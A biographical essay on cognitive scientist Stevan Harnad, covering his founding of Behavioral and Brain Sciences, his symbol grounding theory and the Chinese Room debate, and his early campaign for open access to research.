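# Stevan Harnad: a professional biography

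## McGill, Princeton and the founding of Behavioral and Brain Sciences, to 1979

Stevan Harnad (born in Budapest in 1945) is a Canadian cognitive scientist. He founded the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, formulated the symbol grounding problem (the question of how symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them), and campaigned for free online access to research. After studying at McGill University in Montreal and at Princeton, he held research posts at the New Jersey Neuropsychiatric Institute (1971–73) and Rutgers Medical School (1973–76), and from 1977 he edited his journal from Princeton. Harnad's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as an associate researcher in Marseille in 1993 and at the University of Southampton from 1994, first as professor of psychology and later in electronics and computer science. He was Canada Research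 Chair in cognitive sciences at the Université du Québec à Montréal from 2001 to 2015, and stopped editing the journal in 2002.

### Hebb, Jaynes and the two hemispheres

Harnad told Richard Poynder in an interview that he studied music at Quebec's provincial conservatory and psychology at McGill. In 1964 he enrolled in the introductory psychology course of Donald Hebb (1904–1985), expecting to hear about Freud. Hebb held that thoughts are physical events in the brain, perhaps activity reverberating around circuits of neurons ("cell assemblies"), and that psychologists should infer these hidden processes from behaviour and test the inferences. In *D. O. Hebb* (1985), his obituary of Hebb, Harnad recalls that Hebb then told the class that the cell-assembly theory was almost certainly wrong, but that a wrong theory could still point research in the right direction. Harnad writes that he regards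 everything he does in psychology as inspired by Hebb. He also admits that Hebb's pupils tend to credit their teacher with everything good in the field, and leaves historians to decide whether he is biased.

He earned his BA in 1967 with an honours thesis that was, as far as he knew, the last one Hebb supervised. He earned an MA in 1969 with a thesis on "visual disappearances", in which part of an image disappears while a person looks at it steadily.

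Princeton gave him a second MA in 1971. He first researched the differences between the brain's two hemispheres, the left of which handles most language processing in most people. In a short 1972 paper, he wrote about creativity, quick sideways eye movements and the nondominant hemisphere, usually the right. He earned his living in psychiatric research. With Leonide Goldstein of Rutgers Medical School, he wrote a chapter on brain-wave evidence of normal and abnormal relations between the hemispheres. His largest work of these years was *Lateralization in the Nervous System* (1977), a volume he edited with Goldstein and three others. He and the brain researcher Robert Doty wrote its opening overview of about thirty pages.

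In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), a lecture in memory of the Princeton psychologist Julian Jaynes, Harnad says he "made a shipwreck" of his doctoral studies on the hemispheres. Jaynes took over as his thesis supervisor for a while, without success, and Harnad went without the degree for two decades before completing it in the early 1990s.

Jaynes became known for *The Origin of Consciousness* (1976). He argued that consciousness depends on language and came late in human history, and that the early Greeks heard gods telling them what to do where later people would think for themselves. Harnad never adopted the theory, since he holds that any creature that can feel is conscious, with or without words, but he writes that he owes Jaynes a great deal. Jaynes also co-edited the 1977 volume and pushed Harnad into founding a journal.

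### The 1975 conference on the origins of language

Harnad's interest in the hemispheres had meanwhile grown into an interest in how language began. The Société de linguistique de Paris had banned theories on that subject in 1866 as hopelessly speculative, and by Harnad's account the ban held, in effect, for over a century. In 1975 he and Horst Steklis, a fellow graduate student, helped to reopen the question with a three-day conference at the New York Academy of Sciences. They and Jane Lancaster edited the proceedings, *Origins and Evolution of Language and Speech* (1976), which fill more than 900 pages of the Academy's *Annals*.

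Harnad calls the conference historic, and the subject has since acquired annual meetings, journals and learned societies. But scholars had not been as silent on it beforehand as he suggests. According to his own footnote at the time, the organisers got the idea from an article on language origins by Gordon Hewes, which *Current Anthropology* had printed with other scholars' comments, so anthropologists, at least, were already debating the subject in print. Not every speaker thought the ban foolish, either. The linguist Paul Kiparsky (1976), in *Historical linguistics and the origin of language*, called it "infamous" but had some sympathy with the scepticism behind it, noting that the society's members had been mainly historical linguists, including some of his own teachers and their teachers.

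Harnad's main paper at the conference, *From Hand to Mouth* (Steklis and Harnad, 1976), connected his new question with his old one. Steklis and Harnad define a language as a system of arbitrary symbols into which one can translate anything that can be said in any natural language, and they use Plato's *Cratylus* as their test case. They then ask which organ an early primate could have used for such a system. The voice had few other uses, but it served mainly to express emotion. Primates had long used their hands to act on objects and adjust to the result, and their hands became available once they were no longer needed as feet.

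In Steklis and Harnad's reconstruction, skilled work in which the two hands do different things favoured control from one side of the brain, in most people the left. Early humans communicated by mime, which shortened with use into gestures that no longer resembled what they stood for. A gesturer could then mislead. Steklis and Harnad trace the proposition to this point, because nobody can sensibly disbelieve an act of pushing a stone, but one can disbelieve a sign meaning that someone pushed it. The left hemisphere, which already sequenced skilled movements, came to sequence the gestures too. Early humans added vocal sounds, at first perhaps only for emphasis and then to tell meanings apart, until speech made gesture unnecessary.

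The paper's argument rests mainly on two facts. Most of the stone tools found with *Homo erectus* near Peking were made by right-handers, and deaf signers lose sign language after damage to the left hemisphere, just as hearing people lose speech. The second fact is good evidence that the left hemisphere's role in language does not depend on the voice. Neither fact establishes the paper's central claim, which is about the order of events. Decades later, Harnad still called the whole subject speculative, because language probably arose only once, at least a hundred thousand years ago, and nobody can repeat it.

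He also challenged Noam Chomsky at the conference. Chomsky, a linguist, held that all languages share rules that children do not learn. Harnad asked how language got that way if the rules are neither learned nor logically necessary. Chomsky answered that one might as well ask how the heart got that way. He said that language grows in a child much as an organ does, and that he was interested in why people accept this about the body but resist it about the mind.

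Harnad replied in *Induction, evolution and accountability* (1976). He was willing to suppose that children do not learn the rules, but argued that someone must then explain the rules at an earlier stage. In his view, evolution must have "learned" by trial and error whatever the individual does not, unless the trait follows from physics or logic, and anyone who believes that it does must show how. He warned that an account that meets none of these demands may not be about the real world at all. Chomsky's comparison does not answer this argument, since biologists do ask how hearts evolved. But Harnad did not refute its narrower point that one can describe an organ and its growth in great detail before anyone knows its evolutionary history.

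### A chain letter

*Current Anthropology* gave Harnad a model for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* as well as the idea for a conference. The Chicago anthropologist Sol Tax had founded it in the late 1950s under the sponsorship of the Wenner-Gren Foundation. Its editors sent each manuscript to many referees, passed their comments to the author for revision, and printed the remaining dissent beside the article. Over time they turned this into a fixed procedure called the "CA treatment", in which refereeing and revision were followed by formal commentaries on the revised text and then the author's response. According to Harnad's *Creative Disagreement* (1979), the journal had more than 7,000 subscribers after twenty years, and authors competed for the treatment.

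Harnad recalls that when he enthused about the journal to Jaynes and lamented that their own field had nothing like it, Jaynes told him to found one. His account is the only source for that conversation. The next step is documented in his letter, which he later printed in the new journal as an *Editorial* (1978).

In the autumn of 1975, Harnad wrote to about 50 scientists to propose "Current Commentary in the Behavioral and Brain Sciences". He began with the objections that there were already too many journals, that every specialty had its outlets, and that nobody had the time or money for more. In response, he imagined having to give up the journals outside his specialty one by one. He would hold on to *Current Anthropology*, even though its subject was among the farthest from his own, so he concluded that its appeal must lie in its format.

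The letter was a literal chain letter, and it closed with the traditional threat that the last person to break the chain had lost all his grants. Harnad asked each recipient to make at least two photocopies and send them to nominees who were gifted in their specialty, perceptive as critics, articulate, and broad in their interests. Nominees were to do the same and tell him who had nominated them, so that he could publish the family tree of the resulting board. He kept the right to reject nominees.

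Within six months Harnad had over 100 associates, as the journal called its standing body of referees and commentators. Within a year he had a publisher, Cambridge University Press, and the first issue came out in March 1978 under the title *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. By mid-1979 there were 1,500 subscribers and 600 associates. These figures come from an essay by Harnad that was partly an advertisement, but the associates' names are on record. The October 1979 list in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1979) includes Hebb, Jaynes, Chomsky, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several researchers from the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

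His memory of these events later changed. In the *BBS valedictory editorial* (2003), he wrote of 100 original recipients and dated the letter to 1977. The accounts of 1978 and 1979 should be preferred, and they agree on late 1975.

In the *BBS Editorial* (1978), Harnad argued that the field needed a separate journal because the existing ones were all inadequate. He wrote that a paper in a specialty journal rarely became known to even a quarter of the scientists he had in mind, so cognitive psychologists wrote about the brain, and neurobiologists about information, without hearing from people who knew more about those subjects. An author in a theoretical journal received a few anonymous reports, an occasional unsolicited article (usually negative), and eventually some citations. A book review involved only one reviewer and one author, who seldom replied.

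Several statistical journals, including *Biometrika*, were an exception to Harnad's argument that commentary could not succeed within a single specialty. They had for years been printing papers with multiple commentaries and a rebuttal, and their editors had never heard of the anthropologists' version. Harnad took this as a sign that the method had a still greater power, to solve formal problems by jolting people out of fixed ways of thinking. A simpler reading is that commentary needs less breadth of subject than he supposed.

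### How open peer commentary works

Harnad called the journal's method open peer commentary. The journal publishes an accepted article together with signed critiques by many specialists and the author's reply. As he described it in 1979, eight referees from the paper's own field and neighbouring ones first reviewed each submission. They had to find a reason to put the paper before other disciplines, such as that it bore on a live controversy, contradicted something well established, pulled together scattered research or introduced a new method. Harnad planned to send papers without that kind of reach on to specialty journals, and he asked their editors to recommend suitable papers to him.

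An accepted paper, the "target article", then went out to about 100 potential commentators. *Current Anthropology*, Harnad's model, invited only its own associates and tried to give each a turn, which suited a small and fairly coherent profession. Harnad also looked beyond his journal's associates. His office took names from the article's bibliography, the referees and the author, but relied most on literature searches with citation indexes and computer retrieval, then still a novelty. A 1979 grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped to pay for this.

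About 30 per cent of those invited accepted, and each wrote some 1,000 words. Harnad checked the commentaries for style and relevance and tried to keep them from repeating one another, but otherwise interfered as little as he could. He sent commentaries of doubtful quality or relevance to referees. He also sent them all those that reported original data, so that other scientists could safely cite the data. The author then answered all the commentators together, and could often contrast one commentator's views with another's. Later issues had a Continuing Commentary section for anyone who wanted to continue the discussion.

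The contents lists of the first volume of Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1978) fit this description well. The volume has fifteen target articles in twelve groups. The first, by Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss, examined the idea of a "command neuron", a single nerve cell whose firing sets off a whole piece of behaviour. It drew 31 commentaries, close to the 30 per cent of 100 that Harnad reported, including one by C. A. G. Wiersma on the original definition of the term. Two linked articles by Michael Corballis and Michael Morgan on the biological basis of left–right differences in humans, Harnad's own field, drew nearly sixty commentaries, two of which discussed the narwhal, whose tusk grows on one side. In December David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning that it attributes purposes and beliefs to others. Hebb and Jaynes were among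 the commentators.

The same lists include three of the journal's associate editors. Premack and Zenon Pylyshyn each wrote a target article in that first year, and Karl Pribram commented in six of the twelve groups.

### The case against relying on anonymous review alone

In 1979 Harnad explained why it was worth going to so much trouble over papers that eight referees had already approved. He began with three constraints that make an activity science: a theory must not contradict itself, experiments must be able to test it, and scientists must expose their work to correction by their peers. He did not think science was defined by a method, since real research proceeds by guesswork, accident and quarrel. Anonymous review enforces all three constraints, and he had no wish to abolish it. Referees, like voters, need anonymity to judge freely and without making enemies.

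But Harnad saw two problems with closed peer review. First, no higher authority checks the reviewers, who are simply other scientists, and the process tends to be conservative. This conservatism is usually useful, but sometimes referees underrate an original piece of work, or its author never pursues it. Second, closed review hides disagreement. A finished article gives readers an impression of consensus, though specialists may be deeply divided over it. Open commentary would record that division and let students and outsiders see how scientists really deal with one another.

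The journal did what he promised on the second point, but the first is more doubtful. A paper had to satisfy eight anonymous referees before anyone could comment on it openly, so the procedure offered little to authors whose work referees undervalued, though it could help a paper that passed review but would otherwise have gone unread. Harnad came close to conceding this in his farewell editorial. He wrote that the refereeing had been especially rigorous, partly because the journal could publish only 12 to 15 target articles a year, and that he had often wondered whether many of those he rejected would have produced equally valuable exchanges.

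Harnad acknowledged smaller faults from the start, including that the selection of commentators sometimes went wrong. Some used their space to expound their own work, which was often why he had invited them, but occasionally they didn't address the target article at all, and he had to fall back on referees. He also intervened when a criticism became too shrill or personal. The open process therefore depended a good deal on his editorial judgement. He thought the risk was small because authors could answer everything and readers could make up their own minds.

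Some 30 invited scientists chose to take part and some 70 did not. Harnad described this self-selection as the first step in the self-correcting process, but it could equally well skew the result if those with the strongest opinions are also the most likely to accept. The figures he gave in 1979 are not enough to determine which happened.

The editorship supported him through his years without a doctorate, but as editor he could not write commentaries himself. He told Poynder that he had always wished he could answer one article in particular, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

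## Searle's article and the symbol grounding problem, 1980–2001

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the article that Harnad wanted to answer, Searle attacked the view that a computer running the right program literally understands what it reads. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese characters by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that he memorised everything and worked outdoors, so that he was the whole system but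 still understood no Chinese.

Harnad did not think much of Searle's article at first. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) recalls that his associate editor, Zenon Pylyshyn, secured the manuscript in 1979, and that on a quick reading he took it for one more tedious "Granny Objection" to the idea that people are computers. He agreed that an idle program understands nothing, but thought that a running program might well be part of what does the understanding in a person. The referees were favourable, and the article drew 27 commentaries. Two decades later it was still the journal's most influential target article. Pat Hayes, an artificial intelligence researcher, once defined cognitive science as the ongoing programme of showing that Searle's argument is false.

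As umpire, Harnad had to stay out of the debate in his own journal, but in the mid-1980s he was able to join it on comp.ai, a discussion group on Usenet, an early network of online forums. He intended to refute Searle, but found the other refutations so bad that he spent his time defending Searle instead. Searle was reading too, and privately encouraged him to keep going, which puzzled Harnad because he thought they were opponents. He begged Searle to read his published critique, *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989). Searle replied that reasonable people might differ over some of it, but that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point, and asked why he didn't just say so.

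Harnad is the only source for this story, but the 1989 paper does support Searle. Harnad writes in its abstract that the Chinese Room argument shook the foundations of artificial intelligence and that none of the attempted refutations is convincing. He disagreed with Searle about the argument's scope, because he thought it did not work against models that do more than manipulate symbols. He told Poynder that the discussion on comp.ai gave him the idea for what became his most influential paper.

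### Categorical perception

Harnad's problem came from the debate about Searle, but his proposed solution grew out of separate work on categorical perception, in which things in the same category look or sound more alike, and things in different categories less alike, than their physical differences predict. In the standard example, colour, wavelength changes smoothly across the visible spectrum, but people see bands. A green and a blue on either side of a boundary are easier to tell apart than two greens whose wavelengths differ by the same amount. People are born with some such boundaries and learn others.

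Harnad was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 1986–87. In 1987 Cambridge University Press published *Categorical Perception: The Groundwork of Cognition*, which he edited. He wrote the opening chapter, a critical overview of the field, and chapter 18, on how people acquire and represent categories. Categorical perception mattered to him because it means people can perceive sharp boundaries where the physical world has none. A mind that does so has separate categories it can name, and those names could serve as symbols. He used the phrase "symbol grounding problem" in chapter 18, three years before his paper of that title.

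### The dictionary that leads nowhere

Harnad (1990) begins *The Symbol Grounding Problem* by defining a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and rules for combining them. The rules are themselves written in tokens, and they operate only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. Yet the whole system and all its parts must be open to a consistent interpretation. A thermostat does not qualify because, although one can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule is not written anywhere inside it.

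Computationalism is the view that thinking is only manipulating symbols of this kind. Harnad says its leading proponents include the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn, the colleague who had brought in Searle's manuscript.

Harnad illustrates the problem with his own example, in which someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters with others, so the search goes in circles. The task is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way by relying on a language they already knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for a learner with no first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature to help. A system made only of symbols is in the same position, and its symbols mean something only to the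 people who interpret them.

Fodor answered that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad did not dispute this, but he thought that finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that computationalists treated it as if it only required plugging in a camera. He saw a symptom of this problem in programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turn out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Adding a rule about telephones only gives the program more symbols.

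In a footnote, Harnad limited the grounding problem to those who want to explain the mind. An engineer who wants a useful machine, such as an automated dictionary, does not need its symbols to mean anything to the machine.

### Horse and stripes

Harnad's solution starts from two things people can do with what they see. They can discriminate, judging whether two things are the same or different and by how much, and they can identify a thing by naming it.

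For discrimination, he proposed iconic representations, internal copies of the shape an object casts on the senses. A person can tell two horses apart by laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch, without knowing what a horse is. These copies are not enough for identification, because horses cast endlessly many shapes on the retina, and these blend into the shapes cast by mules and donkeys. Identification therefore requires a categorical representation, a copy filtered down to the features that reliably separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but people must learn most of them from experience.

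At this stage "horse" is just a response that someone reliably makes to horses. Harnad does not yet count it as meaning anything, because it cannot combine with other names to state a fact. It acquires that power when names enter into descriptions of further categories, as in the paper's example:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Suppose a girl has learned from experience to pick out horses and stripes. She has never seen a zebra, but someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Her representation of zebras consists only of symbols, but each symbol is connected to a filter on her own senses, so the new word is grounded through them. In principle, she could recognise the first zebra she met. (The Chinese word for zebra means "striped horse", and Harnad planned to print its dictionary entry as a figure.) Harnad held that all the rest of a language could be built up in the same way,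 given a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all".

Harnad claimed only that some names must be elementary, not that "horse" is one of them. He left open how many elementary names a language needs, and which ones, and returned to the question decades later in his studies of dictionaries. He also thought that the first features a person learns could be wrong. People who identified gold by its yellow shine had to find better features once they discovered fool's gold, but "gold" had always been the right word for what they were trying to pick out.

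The zebra is an easy example because horses and stripes are both visible. Harnad does not give a comparable derivation for a word like "promise", and his claim that the whole vocabulary can be built by combining symbols is a conjecture in this paper.

The theory also needs a way to find the right features. Harnad's candidate was connectionism, the modelling of cognition with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Such a network could take in sensory copies, produce a name, be corrected, and gradually give more weight to the features that distinguish horses from other things. He thought this also settled the dispute between connectionists and proponents of symbol systems, since a network alone can connect names to things but cannot combine them systematically, while a symbol system alone can combine names but cannot connect them to things. In 1991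 Harnad, Stephen Hanson and Joseph Lubin reported that networks trained to sort simple stimuli into categories show categorical perception as a side effect. The networks' internal representations of members of the same category move closer together, and those of different categories move apart.

Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that the members of a category share features that a network could find. Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that no single feature seems common to all games, and Fodor took this apparent lack of common features as a reason to think that our basic concepts are innate. Harnad replied that nobody had searched for the features properly, because introspection is a poor way to search and learning networks were new. He also argued that people sort things correctly by sight, so the information must be in what reaches their eyes. That is a good argument for some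 usable difference between horses and non-horses. It doesn't prove that all horses share a feature, but his theory doesn't need one, because a network can also use weighted combinations of features.

### T2, T3 and the limits of Searle's argument

Harnad concluded that cognition cannot be just computation. He later restated Searle's argument in what he considered its proper form. According to computationalism, a mental state is the state of running a certain program, whatever the hardware, so everything that runs the program must have the same mental state. Ordinarily, nobody can check whether another being has a mind without being that being. But if hardware makes no difference, Searle can run the Chinese program himself and check whether he understands Chinese. Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope". Searle finds that he does not understand Chinese, so the computer does not either, or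 at least not because it runs the program.

Harnad thought Searle had claimed too much, because his argument rules out a mind that is all computation but not one that is partly computation. Searle had also concluded that researchers should study the brain, and that the Turing Test was worthless as a sign of understanding. Harnad disagreed on both points, and on the second he distinguished between two tests. In T2, which Alan Turing described in 1950, the candidate must converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a human pen-pal. Harnad insisted that it keep this up for a lifetime. T3, which he first called the Total Turing Test, also requires a robot that can recognise, handle and act on the things it talks about as well as a person can. For a duck, he wrote, the equivalent of T2 would require only quacking, while the equivalent of T3 would require everything a duck can do.

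The Chinese Room argument does not apply to a T3 robot, because the robot needs sensors and limbs. Turning light into electrical signals is not symbol manipulation, so Searle cannot memorise it and can never become the whole system. Nobody can therefore use the periscope on such a robot, but Harnad acknowledged that this is no evidence that the robot understands anything. He also granted that the Chinese Room is not a proof, since someone could always maintain that memorising the rules would create a second mind in Searle's head.

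### Dyer's defence of computationalism

Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended this view in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, a reply to both Searle and Harnad. He imagines a football field full of people who add two numbers by raising and lowering their arms according to rules, though none of them knows they are adding. In the same way, he argues, the man who has memorised the Chinese rules could house a second personality, with its own politics and knowledge of China. Asking the man in English whether he understands Chinese would not reveal whether this second personality does.

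Dyer also gave two answers to the dictionary argument. First, he wrote that programs of the time linked words to internal representations as well as to other words, and that the relations between these representations mirror those between real things: a chair has legs, wood can splinter, and splinters can pierce skin. Second, he argued that if a robot must have senses, a programmer can use one computer to simulate the robot, its senses and the room it stands in. He saw no need for T3 either, because a tester could type "Imagine you are holding an apple in your hand" and ask how it feels against the cheek. He argued that only a system with good representations of bodies and apples would answer well.

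Harnad (1990) replied in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*. The title is his name for an illusion in which people read meaning into a system and then take its further output, interpreted the same way, as confirmation. He thought Dyer had done this with the representations, because calling a data structure "knowledge" or "memory" adds one more interpretation from outside. As for the second personality, Harnad wrote that memorising meaningless symbols could cause nothing but "intense boredom, perhaps a headache". He argued that a simulated environment yields only simulated grounding, just as a simulated aeroplane yields only simulated flight, and that real grounding requires a causal connection between symbols and the objects themselves. In *Harnad responds*, from a later exchange with Dyer, he made the same comparison with planets, arguing that Searle could work through a simulation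 of the solar system by hand without making anything orbit.

Whether these comparisons are fair depends on what thinking is. Nothing flies in a simulated flight, but a simulated calculation gives the actual sum, and Dyer believed that thinking is like calculation. Harnad called that circular, with some reason, but his own comparison with aeroplanes assumes that thinking is like flying. The dispute therefore depends on whether a second mind would appear in the man who memorised the rules. Harnad was confident that none would, but he was drawing on what happens when people memorise ordinary amounts of nonsense, and a program that could converse for a lifetime would require memorising far more.

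### What grounding leaves out

In the 1990 paper, Harnad counted the meaning of a robot's symbols as intrinsic to the robot if the symbols formed a proper symbol system and the robot could discriminate, identify and describe everything they referred to. But he conceded that this was "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning". In the reply to Dyer he went further and wrote that grounding may not be enough to ensure any mental states at all, though he was sure that thinking requires grounding.

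The two 1990 papers are not quite consistent. In a footnote to the reply, Harnad equates whether a system has intrinsic meaning with whether it has a mind. A grounded robot without a mind would then have no intrinsic meaning, which contradicts the main paper. By 1993 Harnad had a formula that removes the conflict. His list of publications includes a reply to a critic titled "TTT Guarantees Only Grounding: But Meaning = Grounding + Feeling", where TTT is the Total Turing Test, or T3. Grounding was now a part of meaning that engineers could aim at and test, while for the rest, he told Dyer, "the only thing left is trust".

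### Steels's robots

The roboticist Luc Steels thought that engineers had already finished their part of the problem. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, points out that in the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could obey an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Shakey's programmers had made every connection between its symbols and what it saw by hand. Steels credits Harnad with asking the better question, whether a robot can establish such connections for itself. In his view, a robot trained on examples does not do so, because people still choose the examples and supply the words.

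His own experiments used robots that play language games. In one game, two robots walk up to a table of colour samples. The speaker silently picks a sample, finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, and names the category. The hearer works out which sample the name fits and points to it. The game succeeds if that is the sample the speaker picked. The robots have to form the categories themselves to succeed at the task, and they coordinate their words through repeated play.

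Steels's standard is in one way stricter than Harnad's. The network in the 1990 paper learns names from a teacher's corrections, which Steels would reject as borrowed meaning, though children also learn most of their words from people who already know them. But Steels asks for far less in scale. Harnad's test requires a robot with the full range of human abilities, and he told Poynder that no existing model of category learning came close to human scale. A robot that names colours on a table shows that this kind of grounding is possible, but it meets very little of Harnad's test. Steels also set feeling aside. Four years later he was more cautious, and the abstract of his talk *Tackling the symbol grounding problem* (2012) describes some aspects of the problem as solved and others as unsolved.

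### Toil and theft

Harnad completed his long-delayed Princeton doctorate while this debate was under way. His CV dates the degree to 1991 and his university profile to 1992. He was a visiting fellow in Princeton's psychology department from 1989 to 1992. He then spent 1993–94 in Marseille at a cognition and movement laboratory run by the CNRS, France's national research centre.

In the zebra example, a person learns a category from a few words instead of from experience. Harnad and Angelo Cangelosi asked whether the advantage of learning this way could explain why language evolved. Their paper *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (2001) describes a simulated world of mushrooms and foragers. Each forager has a small neural network for learning, and those that do best leave the most offspring. All of them first learn two basic categories by trial and error, which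 Cangelosi and Harnad call "toil". They learn to eat mushrooms with one feature and to mark the places where mushrooms with another feature grow. Mushrooms with both features require a further response. Some foragers learn this third category by toil as well, while others learn it by "theft", from the names of the two categories they already have.

Foragers that learned by theft, from names, always outcompeted those that learned by toil, through trial and error. But theft worked only for foragers that had already learned the basic categories by toil, as the argument of the 1990 paper requires. Without those categories, they could not have understood a description made of names. Learning from names also produced the compression and separation typical of categorical perception, which earlier work had found only after learning by trial and error.

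The simulation supports the claim that learning from description beats learning from experience, provided that speakers already have names and use them reliably. It does not explain how foragers came to have names or to combine them into descriptions, which are the harder questions about how language began. The simulated world is also very small, with a handful of features and one category to learn from description. Harnad told Poynder that only humans can choose between the two ways of learning, because other species can acquire new categories only from experience.

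## Southampton and the campaign for free access to research, 1987–2013

The Usenet debate about Searle gave Harnad another cause besides symbol grounding. For ten years he had run scholarly discussions by post, and now he could put an argument online and read the replies within hours. In his 1987 essay *Sky-Writing, Or, When Man First Met Troll*, he ranks the new medium with speech, writing and print. He asks who needs conventional publication when thousands of scholars can read an article a few hours after its author posts it.

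The essay also describes how strangers in a group about language abused Harnad publicly and obscenely. Experienced users had advised him to stay in moderated groups, where one person filters the contributions, but he ignored the advice because he could delete anything dull with one keystroke. He told Poynder that he wrote the essay as therapy for the shock. No editor accepted it at the time, but *The Atlantic* posted it in May 2011.

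Harnad had also discussed Searle's article at length with Chomsky in private, and he asked to post their exchange online. Chomsky declined, saying that Usenet had the wrong audience and that posting would only attract abuse. Harnad came to agree, and set out to bring a better audience online.

### Scholarly skywriting and Psycoloquy

Harnad used the term "scholarly skywriting" for scholars' public written discussion online, in archived threads that anyone can read and comment on. *Scholarly Skywriting and the Prepublication Continuum of Scientific Inquiry* (Harnad, 1990) responded to William Gardner's proposal for a searchable electronic archive of journals, which Harnad thought too modest. Scientists do most of their thinking before they publish, in conversations, seminars and drafts, and he wanted to move that stage online too. By the time a journal has printed an article and others have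 answered it, the author may be thinking about something else. Email could bring the answer while the author was still thinking about the idea.

To keep out the noise, he proposed a pyramid of email groups ranked by expertise. Members could write at their own level and read the level above. They could also send a contribution to a member of the higher group, who would post it if it was good enough. Someone whose contributions regularly passed this test could be elected to that group. Whatever survived the discussion would then go through ordinary refereeing and into an archive, where the commentary could start again.

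Harnad's own experience doesn't obviously support the pyramid. He had worked out the symbol grounding problem in an open group, arguing mostly with students and programmers. When Poynder raised this, Harnad answered that better opponents would have inspired him more, and that people would learn from practice how much filtering a forum needs.

The nearest thing to a trial was *Psycoloquy*, an online journal that Harnad founded with a subsidy from the American Psychological Association, in 1989 by his own account. It had specialist editors and refereed every contribution, but in 1990 it had not yet adopted the pyramid. It was free to read, which makes it one of the first open access journals. But free access was not yet his aim. The 1990 paper does not mention it, and he told Poynder that he was then thinking only of getting everything online.

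### The Subversive Proposal

In 1994 Harnad became professor of psychology at the University of Southampton and director of its Cognitive Sciences Centre. On 27 June, still writing from Princeton, he circulated *Subversive Proposal* (Harnad, 1994), the abstract of a talk for a conference in London that November. He addressed it to people who write what he called "esoteric" work, meaning work they never expect to sell. Such writers want their peers to read and build on their work. He argued that they had let publishers charge for it only because print was expensive and they had no other way to reach readers, an arrangement he called a "Faustian bargain".

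He asked every such author to set up a public archive on a local computer and deposit everything they wrote from then on. They would begin with preprints, the drafts that authors circulate before refereeing. When a journal accepted a paper, its author would naturally replace the draft with the refereed version, and nobody would agree to take it down. Publishers would then have to recover their costs in advance, from universities, learned societies, governments or charges to authors, or lose the business to newcomers who did.

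Harnad predicted that the change to electronic publishing would follow "almost immediately" if all authors took part. The technology existed, and no author needed a publisher's consent to post a draft. A correspondent, Paul Burton, asked why Harnad called the plan subversive. In *Re: Subversive Proposal* (1994), he replied that direct appeals to publish electronically had proved hopelessly slow. His proposal would leave publishing to the publishers and confront them with free copies before they could organise against the plan.

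Harnad had estimated that a purely electronic page would cost less than a quarter as much as a printed one. Lorrin Garson of the American Chemical Society replied that printing and paper made up only about 15 per cent of his society's production costs, so removing them would save little. Harnad compared this to working out the advantage of cars from the saving on horse feed, because Garson had started from an organisation built to produce paper. He also cited *Psycoloquy*, which cost about 25 cents a year for each of its estimated 40,000 readers, or some $10,000 in total, though he acknowledged that it was much smaller than *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. This example showed that a refereed journal could be cheap, but not that a large chemistry publisher could cut its costs by three quarters.

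Authors did not do what he asked. In *The 1994 Subversive Proposal at 15*, Harnad (2009) reexamined his proposal and found much of it muddled. The word "esoteric" was a distraction, and he should have said "refereed journal articles". He had recommended file servers although the Web already existed. The worst flaw was that the plan began with unrefereed drafts. Physicists were used to sharing these, but authors in most fields did not want to, because they feared embarrassment or, in some subjects, harm to public health. The plan therefore could not reach their refereed papers.

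It is also unclear where Harnad got the idea of free access. He told Poynder that it came from Ann Okerson, a librarian who, as he remembered it, argued in the early 1990s that journal articles should be free as well as online. He thought at the time that she was "balmy". Okerson, who co-edited a 1995 book of responses to the proposal, told Poynder that she did not remember ever calling for free access. She remembered recommending in 1989 that libraries support good journals with lower prices, and from 1991 urging authors to keep their copyright. Harnad knew of no document that could settle the matter, and said that if he had not got the idea from her, he had got it from someone else.

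### CogPrints and EPrints

Harnad then set out to provide the archives. CogPrints, a public archive for papers in cognitive science, followed the model of arXiv, the physics archive founded by Paul Ginsparg. Harnad's CV lists a £240,000 grant for it from JISC, a British body that funds computing in universities. According to *The EPrints story* (Gumpenberger 2009), Southampton doctoral student Matt Hemus designed CogPrints and Harnad launched it in 1997. Harnad's own chronology gives the launch year as 1998.

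In 1998 he also moved from psychology to electronics and computer science at Southampton, where the programmers worked. (The University of Southampton's *Emeritus Professor Stevan Harnad* page gives his present title.) The same year he started a mailing list that became the American Scientist Open Access Forum. There he answered messages as he had on Usenet, quoting passages and replying beneath each one.

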